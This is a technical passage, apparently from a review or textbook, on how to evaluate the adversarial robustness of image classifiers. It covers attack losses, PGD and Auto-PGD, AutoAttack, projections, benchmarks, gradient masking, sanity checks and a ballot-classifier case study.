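For a real network, the search for a solution to each of the $K-1$ problems can still fail, so the equivalence removes the surrogate error but not the search error. Robey and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, BETA, on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. With 30 steps per class, its results were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on every network, and it was about five times faster. A 30-step attack with targeted DLR did as well or slightly better on all nine, so the benefit seems to come from treating the classes separately rather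 than from the margin loss.

Croce and Hein had already compared targeted and untargeted attacks with the DLR loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack with nine target classes gave a lower score than the untargeted attack with five random restarts in 35 of 36 tests, by as much as 12.5 points. The targeted attack had nearly twice as many steps, which accounts for some of the difference. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on most networks.

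Attacking every wrong class would take 999 runs per image on ImageNet, so Croce and Hein attack only the nine with the highest logits on the original image. With more than ten classes, this is no longer equivalent to attacking every wrong class, because the only reachable error might be in a lower-ranked class.

Untargeted attacks are much more likely to reach some wrong classes than others. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks, an average of 243 out of 1,000 cat images were classified as dogs and only 8 as cars. They suspected that the attacks were concentrating on too few classes, and designed a loss called Jitter to spread the search across more classes without a separate run for each. Jitter rescales the logits, measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the correct answer, and adds random noise to the probabilities so that the attack explores different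 directions. It gave the lowest score of four losses on all 19 networks, though the margin over the next best ranged from 0.03 to 13.8 points. Jitter divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, so adding a constant to every logit changes this loss but not the others described here.

### Judging success by the predicted label

Whatever the loss, an attack succeeds when the predicted label is wrong, so the tester should check the label after every step. In the example from Robey and colleagues, a search for the highest cross-entropy could pass through a misclassified point at 0.92 and finish at a correctly classified one at 0.97. An attack that returned only its last image, or the one with the highest loss, would be counted as a failure even though it had found an adversarial example. The sign of the margin loss shows whether the classifier is wrong, but too long a step can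 still carry the image back across the boundary.

Checking for misclassification at each step adds almost no computation, since the attack already computes the logits. Once the attack finds a misclassified image, it should save that image and replace it only with another misclassified one, as Schwinn and colleagues do when they go on to look for smaller perturbations. Average loss is a poor way to compare attacks, because one attack can reach a higher average cross-entropy than another and still find fewer errors.

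Randomised classifiers are a partial exception, because they may get the same image wrong on one run and right on the next. An image that has only just crossed the boundary is therefore an unreliable success, and it helps to keep lowering the probability of the true class. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomised defences, cross-entropy gave a lower score than DLR.

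## Running the search for a worst-case image

Once the tester has fixed the allowed set and the loss, an attack searches the set for the image with the highest loss. Most attacks follow the gradient, and computing it takes two passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass computes how fast the loss changes with each pixel.

### From one step to many

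The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from the first section takes a single step of the full budget, then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

$$x'=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x,y)\big).$$

In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long jump can overshoot.

PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. A run goes as follows:

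1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the allowed set. Random starts let repeated runs climb towards different maxima.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a step of size $\eta$, which is $\eta\,\text{sign}(g)$ under ℓ∞ and $\eta\,g/\|g\|_2$ under ℓ2. For a linear loss, no other step of that size raises the loss more. The step also keeps its length when the gradient is small.
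4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest image in the allowed set.
5. Check the predicted label, save the image if the classifier gets it wrong, and go back to the gradient until the steps run out.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values (0.98, 0.40), and the search has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. Suppose also that the loss always rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker, so the gradient signs are (+, −).

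| Step | After the gradient step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9878, 0.3922) | (0.9878, 0.3922) |
| 2 | (0.9957, 0.3843) | (0.9957, 0.3843) |
| 3 | (1.0035, 0.3765) | (1, 0.3765) |
| 4 | (1.0078, 0.3686) | (1, 0.3686) |

The second pixel reaches the edge of the budget on the fourth step. The first pixel can increase by only 0.02, or about 5/255, and stops at 1. FGSM would reach the same image in one step, because the gradient's signs never change.

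The two methods give different results when the sign of a pixel's gradient changes during the search. Suppose the loss is highest with the second pixel at 0.388. FGSM overshoots to 0.3686. PGD passes the best value on its second step, then alternates between 0.3843 and 0.3922 until the run ends. Halving the step to 1/255 would move the pixel from 0.3843 to 0.3882, almost exactly the best value.

### Bringing the image back into the allowed set

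Under ℓ∞, the projection treats each pixel separately and moves any value outside the interval $[\max(0,x_i-\varepsilon),\ \min(1,x_i+\varepsilon)]$ to the nearer endpoint. Liang and colleagues prove that an attack can apply the budget and the pixel range in either order and still get the exact projection.

If the total change $\delta$ is too long in ℓ2, multiplying it by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ shrinks it to the budget. If it is too large in ℓ1, the projection subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to $\varepsilon$. Both formulas ignore the pixel range, and attacks lose part of the allowed set when they combine the formulas with that range.

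Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a long step from (0.98, 0.40) produces a change of (0.6, 0.5). The table shows the change that remains after each type of projection.

| Distance | Budget first, then pixel range | Pixel range first, then budget | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.02, 0.32) | (0.02, 0.50) | (0.02, 0.50) |
| ℓ1 | (0.02, 0.20) | (0.01, 0.49) | (0.02, 0.48) |

Applying the budget first leaves much of it unused, because the formula assigns a large share to the first pixel, which can barely change. In the ℓ1 case, the attack uses only 0.22 of its 0.5 budget. For ℓ2, Liang and colleagues show that either order always gives an allowed image, though not always the nearest one. They found that applying the pixel range first gives a much better approximation.

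The ℓ1 attacks in use before 2021 applied the budget first. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out the exact projection onto the ℓ1 ball and the pixel range together. If $u$ is the image after the gradient step and $\gamma_i$ is the room pixel $i$ has left in the direction it moved, the new size of its change is

$$|\delta_i|=\max\{0,\ \min(|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ \gamma_i)\}.$$

If the changes fit the budget after the pixels are clipped to their valid range, $\lambda$ is 0. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the value that makes the absolute values of the clipped changes add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. Sorting the pixels is enough to find $\lambda$, so the exact projection takes essentially as long as the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

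The error matters most for ℓ1 because the usual budget of 12 is large and ℓ1 steps concentrate it in a few pixels, which soon reach black or white. Croce and Hein simulated such steps and found that when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the approximate projection landed deep inside the allowed set, while the exact projection stayed at its edge. An attack that uses the approximate projection therefore has trouble reaching the images at the edge, where the highest losses usually are. Switching two existing attacks to the exact projection improved them in almost every comparison.

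The pixel range also changes which ℓ1 step is best. The attacker pushes the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values had no limits, the steepest step would put the whole budget into the first pixel. For random pixel values and a budget of 12, the best step changes about 25 pixels on average. Croce and Hein built an attack called ℓ1-APGD on these results. It starts by changing a fifth of all values per step, then changes fewer as the search settles. It also spends the first 60% of its steps in larger sets, with three times and then twice the budget, and projects the result back each time. An image on the edge of the small set is inside the larger ones, where it is easier to reach.

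### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Steps must be long enough or numerous enough to cross the allowed set. At a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 can't move a pixel more than 5/255 from where it started. Steps that are too long overshoot the maxima.

Croce and Hein tried steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$ on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, with and without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step). Steps of $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum gave the lowest score most often, but the best choice varied between networks. Steps of $2\varepsilon$ were much worse on most networks but the best on a few. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of those few networks were too misleading to follow, so that long steps worked as a kind of random search.

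Adding steps doesn't make up for a bad step size. In runs of 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, the loss soon levelled off at all but the smallest, and the smallest gave no better results in the end. A paper that reports "PGD with 1,000 steps" may therefore have used a weaker attack than one that reports 100 steps.

Restarts give the attack more chances to find an adversarial example. If a run from a random start succeeds on an image with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^R$. With $p=0.2$, five runs all fail about a third of the time, and twenty runs all fail about 1% of the time. Restarts don't help when the attack can't reach an image's adversarial examples from any start.

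In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE, an older ℓ1 version of PGD, on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, first with one run of 100 steps and then with ten. The extra runs lowered the score on all twelve, by between 0.7 and 10.8 percentage points. But on eleven of the networks, a single 100-step run of ℓ1-APGD gave a lower score than all ten SLIDE runs together, so improving the search helped more than using ten times the computation. For another attack, B&B, ten runs of 100 steps worked much better than one run of 1,000.

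### Auto-PGD's step-halving rule

Auto-PGD chooses the step size during the run, so that the tester has to set only the number of steps. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the ℓ∞ set. Each update combines the new step with a quarter of the previous movement:

$$z=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,s(g)\big),\qquad x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big),$$

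where $P$ is the projection and $s(g)$ is the sign of the gradient or the gradient scaled to length 1.

At fixed checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve $\eta$. In a run of 100 steps they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack has a long first phase for exploring and checks more often later. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
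- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since.

In the first phase, for example, the loss has to rise in at least 17 of the 22 steps, or the search halves the step size. After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps explores with the initial step size for at least 220 steps.

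Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum), using the same amount of computation for each. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The average gain over the best fixed setting was small. Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed setting, and to 48.53% with DLR, compared with 50.47%. A tester who happened to pick the right step size would therefore lose little by using ordinary PGD, but Auto-PGD removes the need to find that step size again for every defence.

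### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

The first is a single run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The second is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of nine target classes. Every run has 100 steps.

FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, solves the minimum-distance problem. It treats the difference between two logits as linear around the current image, which makes the boundary between the two classes a flat surface, and uses the nearest valid image on that surface to choose its next step. It then repeats this from the new image. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes and counts a success if the smallest perturbation FAB finds is within the budget.

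Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes a random square-shaped change to the image, runs the classifier on the result, and keeps the change if the loss improves. It makes up to 5,000 tries per image.

The table gives the robust accuracy of five networks from Croce and Hein's tests under each attack, at the customary ℓ∞ budgets.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
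|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data (CIFAR-10) | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Modified softmax loss (CIFAR-10) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all (CIFAR-10) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry's adversarial training (MNIST) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

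Targeted Auto-PGD is the most dependable of the four attacks. It gave the lowest score on most of the colour-image networks, and it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the others. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy version is useful mainly on randomised classifiers. FAB is no use on those classifiers because it stops on or very near the decision boundary.

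FAB's contribution is clearest in the second row. Targeted Auto-PGD and FAB give almost the same score, but the combined score is more than two points lower than either, so the attacks succeed on partly different images. Square is useful when gradients are unreliable. The k-winners-take-all network's outputs jump as the image changes, and FAB found no adversarial examples for it. Square also gave the lowest score of any single attack on each of the nine MNIST networks.

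For the first network, the other three attacks together lowered the score by only 0.01 points beyond targeted Auto-PGD. Running all four still makes sense because a tester can't know in advance which kind of network is being tested. Even then, AutoAttack's fixed settings can be too weak. With twice as many tries and ten restarts, Square alone lowered the k-winners-take-all network's score to 8.0% on 500 images, less than half the 18.50% found with AutoAttack.

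Croce and Hein later assembled an ℓ1 version from ℓ1-APGD, FAB and an adapted Square Attack. With it, they measured 7.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 12 on a network whose designers had reported 59.63%. AutoAttack has changed little since. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and lists the same four attacks. It also credits AutoAttack with "automatic convergence checks", which overstates what Auto-PGD does. Auto-PGD checks whether to shorten its steps, but it stops after a set number of them even if the loss is still rising.

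### A general solver with a stopping test

PWCF (PyGRANSO with constraint-folding), the solver that Liang and colleagues used in the perceptual-distance experiment, has a test for when to stop. It also works without a projection, so it can handle distances that have no projection formula. PyGRANSO, the underlying optimisation program, accepts functions with kinks, such as neural networks and the ℓ∞ distance.

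Keeping every value of a CIFAR-10 image between 0 and 1 takes 6,144 separate inequalities, two for each of the 3,072 values. PyGRANSO solves a smaller optimisation problem at every iteration to choose its direction, and each extra constraint makes that problem harder. Folding replaces all the inequalities with one. Write each constraint as $c_i(x')\le 0$, so that $\max(c_i,0)$ is the amount by which the image breaks it, and require

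$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(c_i(x'),0)^2}\ \le\ 0 .$$

If one pixel is at 1.03 and another at −0.04, the folded violation is 0.05. The violation is zero only when the image obeys every constraint, so folding doesn't change which images are allowed. It does introduce a kink where the violation reaches zero, which PyGRANSO can handle.

The gradient of an ℓ∞ distance involves only the pixel with the largest change, so a solver that follows it corrects one pixel at a time. Liang and colleagues therefore replaced the ℓ∞ constraint with a separate limit on each pixel and folded those limits too. They also capped the loss, at 0.01 for the margin and at $\ln K$ for cross-entropy, since any image whose loss exceeds the cap is certainly misclassified. Without a cap, the solver kept raising the loss and was slow to return to the allowed set. Finally, PWCF makes short trial runs from ten random starts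 and continues only the most promising.

PyGRANSO's stopping test measures the total constraint violation and estimates how close the image is to a stationary point, where no small move improves the loss without leaving the allowed set. At the top of a smooth hill the gradient is zero, but at a kink it needn't be. On a pitched roof, the slope is +1 on one side of the ridge and −1 on the other, never in between. PyGRANSO therefore collects the gradients of the loss and the constraints from its latest iterations and looks for a weighted combination that nearly cancels out. It stops if it finds one and the violation is small. If it reaches the iteration limit first, the tester can use the violation and the stationarity estimate to judge how far the search was from finishing.

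Passing the test doesn't prove that the search has found the worst image, since a stationary point may be a poor local maximum. The image may also exceed the budget. Liang and colleagues used a tolerance that accepted violations of up to 0.01, which could in principle let one pixel exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 by a third. So a tester should move the final image back into the allowed set and check its label again.

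On 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 from ImageNet-100, the solver took about ten times as long as five 100-step runs of Auto-PGD. Liang and colleagues consider this acceptable for testing but probably not for adversarial training, which runs the attack repeatedly.

They also tried PWCF on the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 distances, for which no other attack existed. They used it to estimate the radius of each of 60 images, then attacked the same images at 0.8 and 1.2 times the estimate. If the estimates and the search were perfect, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger one.

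| Distance | 0.8 times the estimated radius | 1.2 times the estimated radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

PWCF had already found a misclassified image within the budget for each of those originals, so its 13% failure rate on the fixed-budget problem directly measures search error. The shortfalls in the middle column mean that a few of the radii were more than 20% too high.

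### When the default limit stops the search too early

Liang and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack's default limit of 100 steps is enough by raising it to 500 for the CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 for the ImageNet-100 images. They recorded the step at which Auto-PGD and FAB found their best result for each image. This step varied widely between images and often came after step 100. Even the higher limits may have been too low for some images. They conclude that the default limit usually stops the search too early.

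For Auto-PGD, this evidence is weaker than it looks. The attack spaces its checkpoints in proportion to the step limit, so a 500-step run can't reduce its step size until at least step 110. The best loss therefore comes late in such a run, while a run limited to 100 steps would have levelled off sooner. In Croce and Hein's experiments, longer runs did reach higher losses, but their losses rose more slowly at first. A late improvement in the loss also doesn't affect robust accuracy if the image was already misclassified at step 30. A higher limit lowers the measured robust accuracy only if the longer run finds errors on images still classified correctly after the shorter one.

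### One loss, one solver and a badly wrong score

Liang and colleagues attacked networks trained to resist perturbations, pairing each of two solvers (Auto-PGD and PWCF) with each of two losses (cross-entropy and the margin loss). Under "all four" in the table, an image counts as robust only if it survives every combination.

| Dataset and budget | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | All four |
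|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 of 12 | 73.29% | 0.97% | 0.00% | 17.93% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 94.61% | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.03 | 90.81% | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 of 4.7 | 75.04% | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ of 0.016 | 75.04% | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

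PWCF with cross-entropy leaves the CIFAR-10 network with 88.71% accuracy under ℓ∞, only two points below its accuracy with no attack. The four combinations together bring the same network down to 67.26%. Changing only the loss to the margin gets PWCF to 68.20%, so neither the solver nor the loss is bad in itself. Liang and colleagues think the cause is scale. The gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises, while the constraint violation stays the same size or shrinks, so the solver no longer balances the two. The margin's gradient doesn't grow like this. Auto-PGD avoids the problem because it sets the length of its steps separately.

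No single combination matched the joint score except under ℓ1, where the score was already zero. On ImageNet-100 under ℓ2, the best combination gave a score of 42.44%, and all four together gave 40.46%. Most of that reduction came from using both losses, since Auto-PGD alone reached 40.86% with both. Adding PWCF to Auto-PGD with both losses never lowered a score by more than 0.4 points. For ordinary ℓp tests, adding a second loss therefore takes much less computing time to improve the result than adding a solver that takes ten times as long. PWCF is most useful for other distances and for its stopping test.

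### Why solvers succeed on different images

When the budget equals the radius, the attacker has very little choice. For the three-pixel linear classifier with weights (3, −1, 2), the ℓ1 radius is 1/3, and the only perturbation of that size that causes an error lowers the first pixel by 1/3. With a budget of 0.5, many others also work. The attacker can lower the first pixel by 0.4, lower the first and third by 0.2 each (a tie, which counts as an error), or make both of those changes and raise the second by 0.1.

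Liang, Liang and colleagues make the same argument about deep networks in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*. If the attack could maximise the classification error itself, every misclassified image in the allowed set would be an equally good answer. For many CIFAR-10 images, the customary ℓ1 budget of 12 is well above the radius, so the set contains a whole region of these answers, some with a few large changes and some with many small ones. Using cross-entropy or the margin loss instead makes the attack more likely to find some of them than others, and so does the way each solver moves. On an ordinarily trained network, where all the attacks succeeded, PWCF's perturbations ranged more widely than Auto-PGD's in how spread out the changes were, even when both used the same distance and loss.

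An image is easy to attack when errors fill a large region of the allowed set, so a large region doesn't by itself explain why attacks fail. The solvers' results probably differ on harder images, where the errors occupy one or two small pockets of the set. A solver that tends to find widespread changes may miss a pocket that only a concentrated change can reach, or vice versa. This tendency is visible on easy images and can determine whether the solver succeeds on hard ones.

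Liang and colleagues conclude that a reliable score requires as many solvers as possible, to cover the most patterns. They add that the number of patterns may be infinite, in which case an accurate score might be out of reach. That is too pessimistic as it stands, because a tester needs only one misclassified image per original, not every kind. The small gains from adding PWCF to Auto-PGD also suggest that, on these networks at least, each solver missed few misclassified images that the other could find. But both follow gradients, so they could be missing some of the same images, which these results would not reveal.

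### Comparing attacks and their implementations

New attacks usually come with evidence that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different networks, amounts of computation and code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) ran the same test on 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, and most of the nine had some defence.

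Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counted the passes. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned the correct label and a gradient of zero, which ended the search without changing the attack's code. The wrapper also saved the best adversarial example from the run, which some implementations fail to do.

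The benchmark ranks attacks by how small a perturbation they find. Cinà and colleagues ran each attack that needs a budget, such as PGD, at ten budgets per image. They doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until they had a lower and an upper limit, then narrowed the gap. Each run therefore had only about a tenth of the total passes.

The measure of success, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. Let $d_i$ be the distance at which the attack fools the network on image $i$, $d_i^*$ the smallest distance found by any attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ the largest of these smallest distances. The published definition uses areas under curves of robust accuracy against the budget. For the images that the network classifies correctly to begin with, it amounts to

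$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\sum_i\max(\varepsilon_0-d_i,\,0)}{\sum_i(\varepsilon_0-d_i^*)}.$$

If the best distances for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 1.5, 2 and 4, its optimality is (1.5 + 1 + 0)/(2 + 1 + 0), or 83%. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known distance on every image, though that distance may still be larger than the true radius. The final score is the average over the networks.

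Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD scored highest, with 97.6% and 97.5%. A good implementation of ordinary PGD reached 93.2% in less than half the time, and FGSM reached 62.9%. Other attacks led under other distances, such as σ-zero under ℓ0 with 98.4%. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, and all the winners vary their step size. No attack reached 100%, which further supports combining several.

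A high optimality doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of robust accuracy at a particular budget. The formula gives the most weight to images with small radii, and the image with the largest radius adds nothing to either sum. So an attack that does well on easy images but poorly on hard ones can rank high and still overstate robust accuracy at 8/255.

Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between implementations of what should be the same attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% in ART, a widely used library. They traced the difference to the default number of restarts. ART restarts the attack five times and the original code runs it once, so ART reached the limit on passes before it could try smaller budgets. The extra restarts would do no harm in an ordinary test at one budget with no limit on passes. The comparison may also be uneven,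 because the 90.9% is for the special ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD and the results list ART's entry as plain Auto-PGD.

Default settings affected other results too. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original Auto-PGD code, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, which used DLR by default, scored 97%. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack computed the gradients of two logits separately, which took two backward passes when one was enough.

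Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. The original B&B code crashed unless every image in a batch was misclassified at the start, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of the FMN attack crashed during the projection. An unsuitable default is harder to notice than a crash because the attack runs to the end and returns a robust accuracy that is too high.

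## Checking whether the search has failed

A failed attack and a robust classifier both produce a high score, so the tester has to check the attack as well as the classifier.

### Gradients that mislead the attack

Many failures come from gradient masking, a property of a classifier that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers had argued that it withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

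The seven defences masked their gradients in three ways. One was through shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because part of the classifier has no useful slope or because of rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the attack has no slope to follow. A CIFAR-10 network using the encoding had 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, but 0% under the new attack. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to give 80%. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% of Mądry's adversarially trained network without the encoding.

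Stochastic gradients come from classifiers that behave randomly. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs, so a gradient computed in one run is for a network that the next run won't use. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step, fixed a numerical instability, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

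Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations, such as running a second network many times to clean up an image before classifying it. PixelDefend, one of the defences that Uesato and colleagues broke, works this way. The gradient of such a computation is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000. The next section describes how to design attacks that avoid each of these obstacles.

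### Masking that nobody designed

Training can also produce masking by accident. Fast adversarial training saves time by using a one-step attack, but partway through a run the network sometimes loses its robustness to every attack except that one, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Under a three-step attack, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%. The attack's limited reach can't explain this rise, because three steps of 2/255 from the original image were also too short to cross the 8/255 budget before the collapse.

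Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, where the network outputs a label and gets a reward if it is right. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. But adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained networks still fooled the networks trained by reinforcement learning, so misclassified images existed within the budget and PGD failed to find them, which is by definition gradient masking.

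Zou and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and recommend combining the method with adversarial training. The combination scored 36.27% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. A gradient-based attack measures that gain poorly because the method works by disrupting gradients. The combination also did best against transferred examples and Square Attack, which is better evidence that some of the gain is real.

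### Five sanity tests

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking an attack's results against relations that would have to hold if the attack were perfect. A tester can turn the main ones into a procedure:

1. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches 0%.** At an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the allowed set contains every valid image, so the attacker can replace the original with a picture of something else. Any classifier that ever predicts more than one label then has a true robust accuracy of zero. A higher score means that the attack is broken, often because the gradient is zero or the code has a bug.
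2. **Check that accuracy never rises as the budget grows.** A larger allowed set contains every image in the smaller one. A rise suggests that the search is getting stuck or that its step size doesn't suit the larger budget.
3. **Check that many steps beat one step.** A search with many steps could take the same single step and stop there. If the one-step attack does better, the longer search has probably got stuck at a local maximum. Plotting the loss after each step helps to find the fault. If the loss doesn't mostly rise, shorter steps may help.
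4. **Check that full access beats limited access.** A white-box attacker can do anything that an attacker who only queries the model can do. If queries, examples transferred from another network or random noise find errors that the gradient attack misses, the model is probably masking its gradients.
5. **Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.** Hardly any real attacker has time for 100 steps but not for 1,000. If accuracy is still falling, the search hasn't finished.

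Carlini and colleagues give two accuracy targets for the first test. The target is random guessing at a budget of 0.5, where every image's allowed set contains the same grey image, and 0% at a budget of 1.

The second test needs a separate attack at each budget. If the tester carries successful images forward from smaller budgets, the score can't rise as the budget grows, so the test can't detect a failed search. Carrying them forward is still right for the final score.

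The fourth test works best when applied to each image separately, because a gradient attack can do better on average and still miss errors that a weaker attack finds. For random noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 tries per image. The thermometer defence had already failed this test in its designers' own results, where examples transferred from another network lowered its accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. The test is less informative for randomised classifiers, which tend to defeat query attacks too.

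The number of steps the fifth test requires varies widely. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks that only query the model may take over 100,000 queries.

Passing all five tests doesn't show that the attack works. A crude attack can succeed at a budget of 1, where almost any large change causes an error, and still miss most adversarial examples at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have mechanically followed a similar list of five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and concluded that the five signs don't cover every case of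 masking and so can't determine whether a defence depends on masking.

### A ballot classifier, from symptom to repair

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot paper. Each image has 40 × 50 grey pixels and is classified as marked or blank. The networks had no defences. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, a ResNet-20, on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly before the attack.

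| Attack and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Auto-PGD, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both cross-entropy attacks fail the first test, since neither gets near 0% at 255/255. Auto-PGD also fails the second, because its score almost quadruples between 4/255 and 16/255. PGD's score doesn't rise, but the same share of images survives at every budget, which suggests that the attack isn't moving those images at all.

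To find out why, Mahmood and colleagues recorded the gradients during a PGD run. At the first step, the gradient was exactly zero for 23 of 500 marked bubbles and 156 of 500 blank ones. These made up 17.9% of the images, close to the 16.6% that PGD failed to change. The match was even clearer for a smaller network trained only on clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles. Its gradient was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones, and its accuracy at 255/255 under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was exactly 50%.

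The zeros came from very large logits. For one image, the ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The software rounded this to zero, which made the cross-entropy gradient zero too, for the reasons given in the section on losses. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a non-zero gradient. Starting from a random point doesn't reliably fix this, because the gradient can be zero there too.

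Mahmood and colleagues fixed the attack by using a loss that doesn't depend on probabilities. The DLR loss needs a third logit for its denominator, so they kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss. With this loss, Auto-PGD fooled the network on every image at a budget of 4/255. They tried the new loss only with Auto-PGD, so the experiment directly explains Auto-PGD's earlier 64.4% but not PGD's 16.6%, though the zero gradients make it very likely that PGD's result has the same cause.

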